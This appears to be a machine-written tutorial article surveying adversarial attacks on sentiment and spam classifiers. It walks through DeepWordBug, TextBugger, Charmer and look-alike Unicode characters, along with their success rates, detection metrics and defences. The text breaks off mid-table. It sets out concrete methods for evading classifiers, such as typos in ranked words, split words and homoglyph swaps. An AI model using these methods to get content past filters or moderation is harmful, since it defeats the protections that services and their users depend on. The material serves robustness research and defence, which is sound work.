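# Character-, word- and phrase-level adversarial attacks on text classifiers, and how detectable each is

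## Text classifiers, three sizes of edit, and what detection means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, social networks use them to find abusive comments, and firms use them to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. This last task, called sentiment classification, is convenient for testing attacks because anyone who can read a film review can check whether the program classified it correctly.

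An attacker can frequently make a text classifier give a wrong answer by changing a letter or a word, while a human still reads the text as expressing the same opinion. Researchers first found this weakness in image recognition. Work from 2013 showed that faint, well-chosen noise could make a neural network misidentify a picture that looked unchanged to the eye. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first word-level attack on a text classifier, in 2016, and adds that their substitutions seriously damaged the meaning.

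### From a review to a label

A neural network works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. *Attacks in NLP*, a set of lecture slides (姜, 2022), uses the example review "I highly recommend it", which becomes four tokens. The network combines the vectors layer by layer to produce one score per category. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the category with the highest probability is the predicted label. In the slides, this review has a probability of 1.00 for positive and 0.00 for negative.

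Attacks on text look very different from attacks on images because text has to be converted into tokens before a classifier can process it. An image is already a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change each pixel by an amount too small to see. Words can't be changed that slightly. To alter "recommend", the attacker has to replace it with a different string of characters, and a reader can usually see the change.

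The model under attack is called the victim classifier. In most published experiments it is either an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, or BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that researchers train further on labelled reviews. Most published success rates come from BERT and similar models of 2018 to 2022, so they don't describe the much larger models that followed.

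Four collections of reviews recur in these experiments. IMDB holds 25,000 positive and 25,000 negative film reviews, according to *TextBugger* (2019), a conference poster about an attack of the same name. Yelp contains customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Rotten Tomatoes, which many papers abbreviate to MR for "movie review", and SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contain short passages from film reviews. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) classes IMDB and Yelp as document-level sets and Rotten Tomatoes as a sentence-level one. Length matters when comparing results because a long review gives an attacker more places to make a change, and each change is a smaller fraction of the text than in a single sentence, where every edit is conspicuous.

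### What makes an edit adversarial

An adversarial example is an edited text that a classifier mislabels but a reader would still give its original label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an open-source library for running such attacks, gives an example. A BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After a program replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

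The condition about the reader is the most important part of that definition. Without it, rewriting a positive review as a negative one would count as an attack, even though the classifier would be right to change its prediction. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that this can easily happen by accident, because changing one word can alter a sentence's meaning, readability and correct label. We therefore learn little from a count of changed predictions until someone has checked what the edits did to the text.

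### Three sizes of edit

Attacks differ in their granularity, the size of the unit they edit. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, show the sizes on a single sentence:

| Size of edit | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it! |
| Character | The movie was absolutely f4ntastic and I loved it! |
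| Word | The film was absolutely fantastic and I loved it! |
| Phrase | The cinematic experience was absolutely fantastic and I loved it! |

These sentences illustrate the categories. Roth and colleagues describe them as attempts to turn a positive prediction negative, but do not report that any fooled a particular model. Their list also includes a subword edit, "fantastical" for "fantastic", which changes part of a word and is between character-level and word-level edits in size.

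A character-level attack swaps, inserts, deletes or replaces single characters. The result may be a typo, a digit in place of a letter, or a character from another alphabet that looks the same on screen. A word-level attack replaces whole words, most often with synonyms, though some attacks also insert or delete words. A phrase-level attack replaces a span of one or more words that forms a grammatical unit and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. In the table, the word edit and the phrase edit both start from the single word "movie", but the phrase edit can replace it with something of a different length. Roth and colleagues give more varied wording as the motive for phrase-level attacks. Longer replacements can read badly, however. One method they describe replaces a word with its dictionary definition, so that "azure seas" becomes "bright blue in color like a cloudless sky seas".

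Sentence-level attacks make larger edits than phrase-level ones, rewriting or adding a whole sentence. "I loved every minute of this wonderful film" would be a sentence-level rewrite of the example because it keeps none of the original construction. Other attacks leave the original text unchanged and add to it. *Adversarial Examples in Text and Audio Data* (Vakanski, 2023) describes a 2017 attack on question-answering systems that cut accuracy from 75% to 36% by adding a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph.

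Surveys do not agree on the boundary between phrase-level and sentence-level attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) defines sentence-level attacks as those that manipulate a group of words together, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes them in terms of groups of words within a sentence. Under either definition, "cinematic experience" could count as a sentence-level edit. Roth and colleagues draw a distinction that is easier to apply: the edits in their survey keep the text's syntactic structure, whereas a paraphrasing model can discard it. A published figure for "sentence-level" attacks may cover either kind of change, so it is worth checking which before comparing it with a figure for phrase-level attacks.

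### The four parts of an attack

Attacks differ in more than the size of their edits. Morris and colleagues observed that most published attacks combine the same four kinds of part: a goal, a set of allowed changes (called transformations in the literature), a method of searching among those changes, and constraints that the changed text must satisfy. They built their library on this scheme, and Roth and colleagues organise their survey around it.

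The scheme can be written compactly. Let F be the classifier, x a text that F labels correctly as y, and x′ the edited text. The attack looks for an x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ y, and C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) all hold,

where each C is a yes-or-no test, for instance "no more than a fifth of the words differ". This is the untargeted goal, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack demands one particular wrong label. With only two labels, positive and negative, the two goals coincide.

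姜 works through a search by hand on "I highly recommend it". The attacker first deletes each word in turn and checks the probability of "positive". Deleting "recommend" lowers it from 1.00 to 0.52, deleting "highly" lowers it only to 0.95, and the other two words hardly matter. The attacker therefore starts by replacing "recommend" with synonyms. "Urge" lowers the probability to 0.72, "commend" to 0.56 and "advocate" to 0.53. The attacker keeps "advocate", though the label is still positive, and moves on to "highly", the next most important word. Replacing it with "inordinately" gives "I inordinately advocate it", which the classifier labels negative. A person would probably still read it as a recommendation, though an oddly worded one.

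This procedure is a greedy search with word importance ranking, and many of the attacks in the library use it. It makes the edit that looks best at each step and never goes back, so it needs relatively few classifier queries but can miss a different combination of words that would have worked. Beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step. Genetic algorithms keep a population of edited texts, recombine the promising ones and change them again at random. Both of these methods explore more combinations than greedy search, but they usually need more classifier queries.

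The attacker in the example needed only the classifier's output probabilities. An attack under that condition is a black-box attack. In a white-box attack the attacker also has the model's internals and can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which each token's vector would have to move to make the model's error larger. If l is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, then the effect of an edit is approximately

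change in loss ≈ ∂l/∂x · (x′ − x),

with x and x′ standing here for the vectors of the two texts. One backward pass through the network yields an estimate for every candidate edit, where the black-box attacker has to submit the text again for each deletion and each synonym. The estimate relies on the loss being close to linear around the original text. That assumption can fail, so some attacks use the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then test the shortlisted edits directly. Attackers without access to the internals can also train a stand-in model on similar data, take gradients from that, and hope that the edits carry over.

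An attack's constraints determine the quality of the text it produces and largely determine how often it succeeds. Roth and colleagues point out that loose constraints raise the success rate and lower the quality of the text, so success rates cannot rank two attacks that work under different constraints. The developers of TextAttack also advise against such comparisons in the library's documentation, which lists 24 published attacks. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 examples from SST-2 and measured an accuracy of 77.3%. Accuracy fell to 23.5% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and to 2.2% under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. The gap between the two attacks reflects both the size of the edit and the strictness of the constraints, because DeepWordBug limits the number of character edits, while TextFooler limits word distance, part of speech and sentence similarity.

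### Looking the same and meaning the same

An attack's constraints specify what the edited text should preserve, which can be its appearance or its meaning. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* shows DeepWordBug and TextFooler each changing an LSTM's prediction on the same Rotten Tomatoes review. DeepWordBug's misspelled version counts as a success because it looks almost like the original, and TextFooler's version with synonyms counts because it means the same.

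In the lecture *TextAttack*, Qi (2021), a developer of the library of that name, contrasts two ways of editing a one-line review: "'True Grit' was the best movie I've seen since I was a small boy." One version looks the same as the original but changes "movie" to "moive" and "since" to "snice", while the other keeps the meaning but changes "a small boy" to "a wee lad". Qi labels the prediction negative for both.

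Similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning, or the reverse. "Worst" looks rather like "best" but reverses a review, while "wee lad" means much the same as "small boy" and shares almost no letters with it. A misspelling can be easy to understand but still be an obvious mistake, which a spelling checker may correct before the text reaches the classifier. Synonyms leave no spelling mistakes, but a near-synonym may shift the meaning, break the grammar or sound wrong. Qi gives "a miniscule youngster" as an example of a bad synonym edit, commenting that nobody talks like that.

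### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an edit that changes the predicted label:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ texts classified correctly beforehand.

The attack success rate excludes texts that the classifier already gets wrong, since there is nothing left to attack. The library's developers give an example, again with DeepWordBug and an LSTM. Out of 200 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the model misclassified 43 before any attack. The attack ran on the other 157 and failed on 29, so it succeeded on 128, a rate of 128 ÷ 157, or 81.5%. Some papers instead report accuracy under attack, the share of all texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, which here is 29 ÷ 200, or 14.5%. The successful attacks needed 32.7 queries to the model on average, which matters when the classifier's owner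 charges for queries or limits them.

The share of words changed is the number of altered words divided by the number of words in the text. In the same run it was 15.5%, or about three words per review, since reviews averaged 19 words. A word with one changed letter ("f4ntastic") counts the same as a substituted word ("film").

Edit distance usually means Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Changing "kitten" to "sitting" takes three edits, and changing "fantastic" to "f4ntastic" takes one. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "moive", takes two. Edit distance suits misspellings but is close to useless for synonyms. Changing "movie" to "film" takes five edits, while changing "best" to "worst" takes only three, even though it reverses the meaning.

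Perplexity stands in for fluency. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how improbable the model finds the text as a whole:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where n is the number of tokens and tᵢ is the i-th of them. Lower values go with more ordinary text. In 姜's example GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives "I highly recommended it" a perplexity of 23 and the ungrammatical "I highly recommendation it" a perplexity of 200. The measure is blind to the original, however. A fluent sentence that says the opposite gets a perfectly good score.

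Comparing the edited text with the original is the job of the similarity score. An encoder, a model trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Attacks set a threshold and discard candidates that fall below it, and many apply the same test to single words. With a threshold of 0.82, a replacement word that scores 0.85 passes and one that scores 0.63 does not. Morris and colleagues, in their study of constraints, report that the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice, reaches a correlation of 0.782 with human judgements on a standard test of sentence similarity. That correlation is respectable, but the score can still differ considerably from human judgement on any one sentence. Word vectors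 also place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" near each other, because they appear in similar contexts. This is a serious problem in sentiment classification, where replacing a word with its opposite can reverse the sentiment of the text.

Label preservation means that readers give the edited text the same label as the original, so only people can judge it. Experimenters show readers the edited texts, ask for a label and count how many match the original. Preserving the label differs slightly from preserving the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. With reviews, the reverse is more common, since a sentence can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably favourable. Readers asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes because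 only a few words differ, so Morris and colleagues recommend asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and requiring an average of at least 4.

### Three senses of detection

An edit that preserves both a text's meaning and its label may still be detectable, and papers use "detectable" in at least three senses.

The suspicion rate is the share of texts that readers judge to have been altered by a computer. Experimenters normally mix edited texts with untouched ones, which also shows how often readers suspect unaltered texts. An edit can look suspicious even if it contains no spelling or grammar errors. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which doesn't sound like something a reviewer would write. Suspicion also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence may be unremarkable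 in a small child's homework but very odd in an academic paper.

Finding the altered word is a separate task. The localisation rate is the share of altered words that readers correctly point out. A reader can sense that a review is off but blame the wrong word. Most people would spot "moive" at once but put it down to hasty typing rather than an attack. Localisation can therefore be high while suspicion is low, so neither can be inferred from the other.

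Detectors are programs that flag an input as adversarial before or alongside classification. They can use information that readers don't have, such as the underlying character codes or how the victim classifier behaves when a word is removed. But they lack a reader's sense of what people normally say.

Surveys of the field switch between these senses. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* criticizes character-level attacks because a spelling checker can often defend against them, and sentence-level attacks because it is hard to keep the generated text imperceptible. The first objection concerns detection by a program and the second concerns detection by human readers, so they don't compare the two kinds of attack on the same scale.

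Detectors have their own set of measures, which apply to any program that sorts inputs into "adversarial" and "clean":

- recall = adversarial texts flagged ÷ all adversarial texts
- false-positive rate = clean texts flagged ÷ all clean texts
- precision = adversarial texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall, which some papers call the true-positive rate, is the fraction of adversarial inputs that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of unaltered inputs it flags by mistake. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are actually adversarial, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high.

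Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are, and attacks tend to be very common in laboratory tests. *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* reports a best true-positive rate of 99.6% and a best false-positive rate of 6.8% for a detector of universal triggers, which are fixed strings that an attacker can add to any text. These triggers are a different kind of attack from the edits above. If a detector achieved both rates at once on 10,000 texts, half of them adversarial, it would flag 4,980 adversarial texts and 340 clean ones, for a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.97. If only 100 of the texts were adversarial, the same detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 673 clean texts, and its precision would drop to 13% and its F1 to 0.23.

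## Misspellings: DeepWordBug and the spelling corrector

Spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) automated this in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. Their black-box attack, DeepWordBug, ranks the words in a text by their importance to the prediction and then misspells the highest-ranked ones.

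### Ranking the words and misspelling them

Gao and colleagues tried four ways of scoring a word. The examples below score "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". F is the classifier's score for the sentence's original label, and the blank stands for a word the classifier doesn't know.

- Replace-1 score = F(This is definitely my favorite restaurant) − F(This is definitely my ___ restaurant)
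- Temporal head score = F(This is definitely my favorite) − F(This is definitely my)
- Temporal tail score = F(favorite restaurant) − F(restaurant)
- Combined score = head score + λ × tail score, where λ is a weight that the attacker sets

A network that processes text from left to right can compute the head score of every word in one pass. But the head score ignores whatever comes after the word, so Gao and colleagues added the tail score to cover the rest of the sentence.

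The program then goes down the ranking and makes a small change to each word. It can swap two neighbouring letters (turning "Computer" into "Comptuer"), substitute a letter ("Computnr"), delete one ("Compter") or insert one ("Comnputer"). It stops when the total edit distance reaches a limit (30 in the main experiments). The published algorithm doesn't check whether the label has already changed, so it normally keeps editing until it reaches the limit.

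### What the classifier receives

Most people can easily read "Comptuer", but a classifier with a fixed word list can't, because it has one vector for each listed word and a single shared vector for everything else. Gao and colleagues point out that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a typical dictionary has no more than 50,000 words. A random typo therefore almost never produces another listed word. Misspelling "terrible" in a review has much the same effect as replacing it with an "unknown word" marker.

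This also explains why the kind of typo made little difference in their tests, except for swaps, which count as two edits and so use up the limit twice as fast. Lengthening the classifier's word list from 5,000 to 20,000 words did not help either. The shared vector can also be biased towards one class. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, 70% of the unknown words were in spam, so adding typos to a legitimate email pushed the prediction towards spam.

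BERT and similar models don't give up on an unlisted word so quickly. Their tokenizers split it into smaller pieces, starting from the left and taking the longest piece on the list each time. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give the example of a favourable review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a classifier labelled negative once "beautiful" became "beuatiful". Suppose that a tokenizer's list contains "beautiful", "beau", "be", "ua", "ti", "t", "x" and "ful". A real list has tens of thousands of entries and may split these words differently, but the procedure is the same:

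| Spelling | Model with a fixed word list | Model with word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| beautiful | beautiful | beautiful |
| beuatiful (swap) | unknown | be + ua + ti + ful |
| beautful (deletion) | unknown | beau + t + ful |
| beauxtiful (insertion) | unknown | beau + x + ti + ful |

The classifier's training data contains many favourable reviews with the word "beautiful", but the sequence "be", "ua", "ti", "ful" appears rarely, if ever. The vectors for those pieces reflect all the other words that contain them.

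Pruthi and colleagues found that misspellings lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 more than that of an LSTM with a fixed word list, even though word pieces preserve part of a misspelled word. The most damaging single-character edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word-list LSTM's from 79.2% to 58.6%. An LSTM that takes single characters as input dropped from 70.3% to 32.6%. The table suggests a reason. The model with a word list receives the same input for all three misspellings, so an attacker gets only one attempt per word. With word pieces, every typo gives a different input, so the attacker can keep trying until one works.

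Occasionally a typo produces a real word, as when hitting a neighbouring key turns "I loved it" into "I lived it". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP, cites a case in which changing one character produced a different word and led an image generator to draw a different object. Such an edit may not count as adversarial, because it changes the meaning for the reader too.

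### DeepWordBug on reviews

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on customer reviews from Yelp and Amazon, using an LSTM with a word list and a character-level convolutional network. For comparison, they also misspelled words chosen at random and words chosen by gradient, which requires access to the model. The table gives accuracy after each attack, and the DeepWordBug figures are for the best of its four scoring methods.

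| Classifier and reviews | No attack | Random words | Words chosen by gradient | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Yelp | 95.9% | 95.4% | 88.4% | 34.5% |
| LSTM, Amazon | 95.5% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 36.2% |
| Character network, Yelp | 95.3% | 91.2% | 84.8% | 42.8% |
| Character network, Amazon | 95.2% | 93.4% | 84.3% | 46.4% |

Random typos barely harmed the LSTM. On Yelp they lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point, while the same number of typos in well-chosen words lowered it by 61 points. The damage therefore comes from how the attack ranks words, and a classifier that copes well with ordinary careless typing may still be easy to attack.

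The edit limit is generous, however. Reviews in this collection averaged 130 words for Yelp and 83 for Amazon, so 30 single-letter edits in different words would misspell nearly a quarter of the words in an average Yelp review and more than a third in an Amazon one. Readers might still understand such a text, but they would almost certainly notice the misspellings. Gao and colleagues accept that their edits are perceptible but argue that the texts are still adversarial because they keep the same meaning.

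They also found that misspellings made for one LSTM fooled others, even those with different word vectors, cutting accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. An attacker could therefore craft the misspellings on a stand-in model and submit only the finished text to the real target.

### TextBugger and the commercial services

TextBugger, first published in December 2018, makes better use of each edit. It looks for the sentences that contribute most to the label and then ranks the words within them by deleting each in turn. For every important word it tries five changes:

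- inserting a space ("awf ul")
- deleting a letter other than the first or last
- swapping two neighbouring letters inside the word
- substituting a look-alike character or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish", with a zero)
- replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors ("silly")

The first four are character edits and the last is a word edit. TextBugger keeps the edit that lowers the classifier's confidence most, then moves to the next word. The attack ends when the label changes, and fails if the similarity score falls below 0.8. DeepWordBug instead picks its misspellings at random.

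The experiments in *TextBugger* included sentiment services that companies were selling at the time. These are the results on IMDB reviews:

| Service | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success rate | TextBugger success rate | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
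| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |

DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case, whereas TextBugger needed to alter only two or three words per IMDB review against Amazon's service, though the reviews averaged 216 words. One complaint about a Jodie Foster film went from 100% negative to 89% positive after TextBugger split "weak" into "wea k" and put a look-alike character in both "Unfortunately" and "terrible".

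TextBugger can also use synonyms, so its success rate isn't purely a character-level result, but synonyms were among its least-used edits. It mostly inserted spaces against Microsoft and Amazon, and mostly used look-alike characters against IBM.

These figures describe the services as they were when tested. The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem in the next version, and the services have had years to change since. The test still shows that the weakness existed in commercial products, not only in small models trained in a laboratory.

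### Do spelling checkers stop these attacks?

Many papers dismiss character-level attacks, arguing that a spelling checker can undo them. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) repeats the claim and cites Pruthi and colleagues as evidence.

In the first tests, spelling correction restored only part of the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues ran the attacked text through a free autocorrection program before giving it to an LSTM that sorts news stories into four topics. DeepWordBug had cut the model's accuracy from 88% to between 12% and 15%. Correction raised it to 82% when the attack had inserted letters, but only to 62% when it had deleted them. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, accuracy after correction was 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

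*TextBugger* reports a similar test on reviews, using Microsoft's spelling checker, which takes the surrounding words into account. On IMDB, TextBugger's success rate fell to between 21% and 32% on the four services and fastText, a free classifier from Facebook. DeepWordBug's fell to between 10% and 16%. TextBugger did better partly because the checker changed fewer than one in ten of its synonyms. On the shorter Rotten Tomatoes reviews, TextBugger still succeeded 29% to 38% of the time.

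A spelling corrector removes most of these typos, but both experiments favored it because the attacks chose their misspellings to fool a classifier without one. An attacker who knows about the corrector can include it in the search and look for typos that it misses or changes into the wrong word.

A spelling checker could also serve as a detector by flagging any text that contains an error instead of correcting it. But honest reviewers make mistakes too. In the TextBugger study, readers saw a mixture of original and attacked texts, and 34.5% of all the errors in it had been there before the attack. A detector that treats every misspelling as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms, and it would still miss typos that happen to be words, such as "lived".

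### A corrector trained on typos

Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger corrector and let the attacker search for attacks on the corrector and classifier together. Their word recogniser, a small neural network, takes in the misspelled sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The classifier then takes the predicted words as input. Because the recogniser is separate from the classifier, the same recogniser can protect several classifiers.

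The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping a word's inner letters has no effect on the recogniser. Other typos change the representation, and Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser to correct these by having it predict the original words of film reviews they had corrupted with typos.

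The main recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Three fallbacks were compared for words outside it: passing the word through unchanged, consulting a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing the word with a neutral one such as "a".

The attacker could swap, delete or insert letters, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, and it had to leave very common words and words of fewer than four letters alone. These rules come from psychological research which found that people can understand words whose inner letters are jumbled if the first and last letters stay in place. When Pruthi and colleagues checked whether the edits preserved the label, a human reader's judgement of the sentiment matched it for 48 of 50 attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unchanged ones.

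The attack tried every permitted single edit until one changed the label. If none did, it kept the most damaging edit and looked for a second. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was as follows:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Further training on attacked reviews | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an existing spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
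| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Even with the best defence, one edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 13 points, compared with 44 points without any defence. The paper that others cite as proof that spelling correction works therefore reports a large but incomplete recovery. The results also vary greatly by type of edit. The recogniser with a neutral fallback kept accuracy at 88.3% against swaps alone, the same as without an attack, but accuracy was 78.0% against insertions.

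The most accurate recogniser did not give the best protection. The version with the second vocabulary got 6.9% of words wrong and the neutral version 10.6%, yet the neutral version was more robust. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of (distinct outputs ÷ misspelled versions tried).

For a classifier that uses characters or word pieces, 100 misspellings of a word produced about 30 distinct outputs when the recogniser passed unknown words through, 15 when it used the second vocabulary, and 11 when it replaced them with the neutral word "a". Each distinct output gives the attacker another chance to fool the classifier, so using "a" leaves fewer options, although it also discards information.

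That loss of information can lower accuracy even when there is no attack. On a different task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, the neutral fallback lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced correctly spelled names.

### Charmer and the rules about which letters to edit

All these results depend on what the attacker may change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests how much these limits matter using Charmer, an attack that can edit any character in the text, including spaces and punctuation.

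Charmer treats every letter and every gap between letters as a position. "Hello" has eleven positions, made up of five letters and six gaps, counting the two ends. Putting a character in a gap is an insertion, changing a letter is a substitution, and removing a letter is a deletion. An average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions, and SST-2 reviews use 55 different characters, so there are roughly 12,000 possible single edits, and trying them all in every round would be slow.

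The program therefore takes a shortcut:

1. It places a space at each position in turn and records how much closer the classifier comes to the wrong label.
2. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. It tries every available character, and deletion, at those positions.
4. It keeps the single best edit and, if the label hasn't changed, starts again from step 1.

Each round of Charmer takes about 1,300 queries on an average sentence, a ninth of the full number, and the attack allows up to ten rounds. DeepWordBug ranks the words once at the start, but Charmer repeats the ranking after every edit because one change can alter the importance of the others.

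Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with earlier attacks on a BERT classifier for SST-2. The edit distance and similarity are averages, and the Pruthi attack is the one described above.

| Attack | Success rate | Edit distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100.0% | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.9% | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 0.91 |
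| TextFooler (synonyms) | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 |

Charmer needed to change one or two characters per review, and it most often added a punctuation mark. A faster version that tests only one position per round also succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 reviews against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 language model from Meta.

A low similarity score may reflect the misspelling and not a change of meaning, because the encoder that computes the score receives the same misspelled word as the classifier. Perplexity has a similar problem. GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but "This film is goodd" gets 1,045. A filter based on perplexity would flag the harmless typo much more readily than the reversal of meaning.

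Abad Rocamora and colleagues then ran Charmer against two defences. One was the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues. The other, which Jones and colleagues proposed in 2020, groups words that typos could turn into one another and gives each group a single code, so that the classifier can't distinguish between its members. The attack first followed five rules from the earlier research, and then the experimenters lifted them one at a time:

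| Rule lifted | Success against the word recogniser | Success against grouped words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Leave the last letter alone | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Leave the first letter alone | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100.0% | 100.0% |

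Grouping words looks almost perfect in the first row and almost useless in the last. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4% to 83.9%. Even with every rule in force, Charmer succeeded 70.3% of the time against the word recogniser, which left only about 26% of reviews correctly classified. Pruthi and colleagues measured 68% accuracy after two edits. Charmer could make up to ten edits and use any lowercase letter, whereas the earlier attack had to substitute neighbouring keys.

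Some rules matter more than others partly because the recogniser gives special weight to a word's first and last letters, so an edit to either does more damage than one in the middle. A space does even more damage because it splits one word into two, each with a new first or last letter. When Charmer replaced a letter of "charming" with a space, the corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running". It also turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". Both times, it removed a word of praise that a person would probably have recognised.

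Whether this defeats the claim about spelling checkers depends on which edits count as fair. The rules keep every word readable, and the check by Pruthi and colleagues on 100 reviews applies only to edits that follow the rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a review can lose a word and keep its overall opinion. That is plausible when the edit is a stray comma or space, but they support it with a similarity score, not readers' judgements. Their case is stronger as a matter of security, since an attacker doesn't have to leave the first letter alone, and TextBugger was already inserting spaces in 2018.

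### Training the classifier on misspellings

Instead of correcting the text, a defender can train the classifier on misspelled reviews, a method called adversarial training. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes white-box versions, which build the worst-case change into a specific model's training loss, from black-box versions, which train a general-purpose model to withstand adversarial samples.

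Results on adversarial training conflict so far. Pruthi and colleagues gained only about one point from it, as the table above shows, and found that their models did not generalise to attacks on new words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success running Charmer throughout training, limited to one edit, and penalising the model both for wrong answers and for changing its prediction when the text changed. Charmer's success rate with one edit fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by five points. The model would then classify about 69% of reviews correctly against an attacker who could edit any character, up from 33%. Both groups kept generating new attacks as the model changed, but they used different training objectives and allowed different edits, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

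This protection did not extend to synonyms. TextFooler fooled the ordinary model on 95.16% of reviews and the model trained on misspellings on 95.17%. Training on word substitutions reduced TextFooler's success rate to 71.4%, but it raised Charmer's slightly, to 67.3%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 80.9%.

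## Invisible and look-alike characters: the Bad Characters study

A careful reader can find most misspellings, but an attacker can also change a text's underlying character codes without changing how it looks. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) sorts such edits into four classes and tests them on classifiers and translation programs.

### Codes and shapes

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode, the standard nearly all software follows, gives each character its own number, called a code point, and covered 143,859 characters at the time of the study. To display text, software reads the code points, follows any instructions among them (such as "write from right to left") and draws the matching shapes from a font. Readers see only the shapes, but a tokenizer works on the code points.

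Characters with different code points can look the same. The Latin letter "a" is code point 97, and its Cyrillic look-alike is 1072. In 2021 Google Translate left "paypal" as "PayPal" when translating it into Russian, but when the word contained a Cyrillic "а", it produced "папа", which means "dad".

If the word "beautiful" in a review contains a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, the classifier receives an unknown word or unfamiliar pieces, just as it would with "beuatiful", but the reader sees no typo.

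### The four classes

| Class | Change in the stored text | What the tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Characters with no shape or width, placed between or inside words | Extra unknown tokens, or a word broken into shorter pieces |
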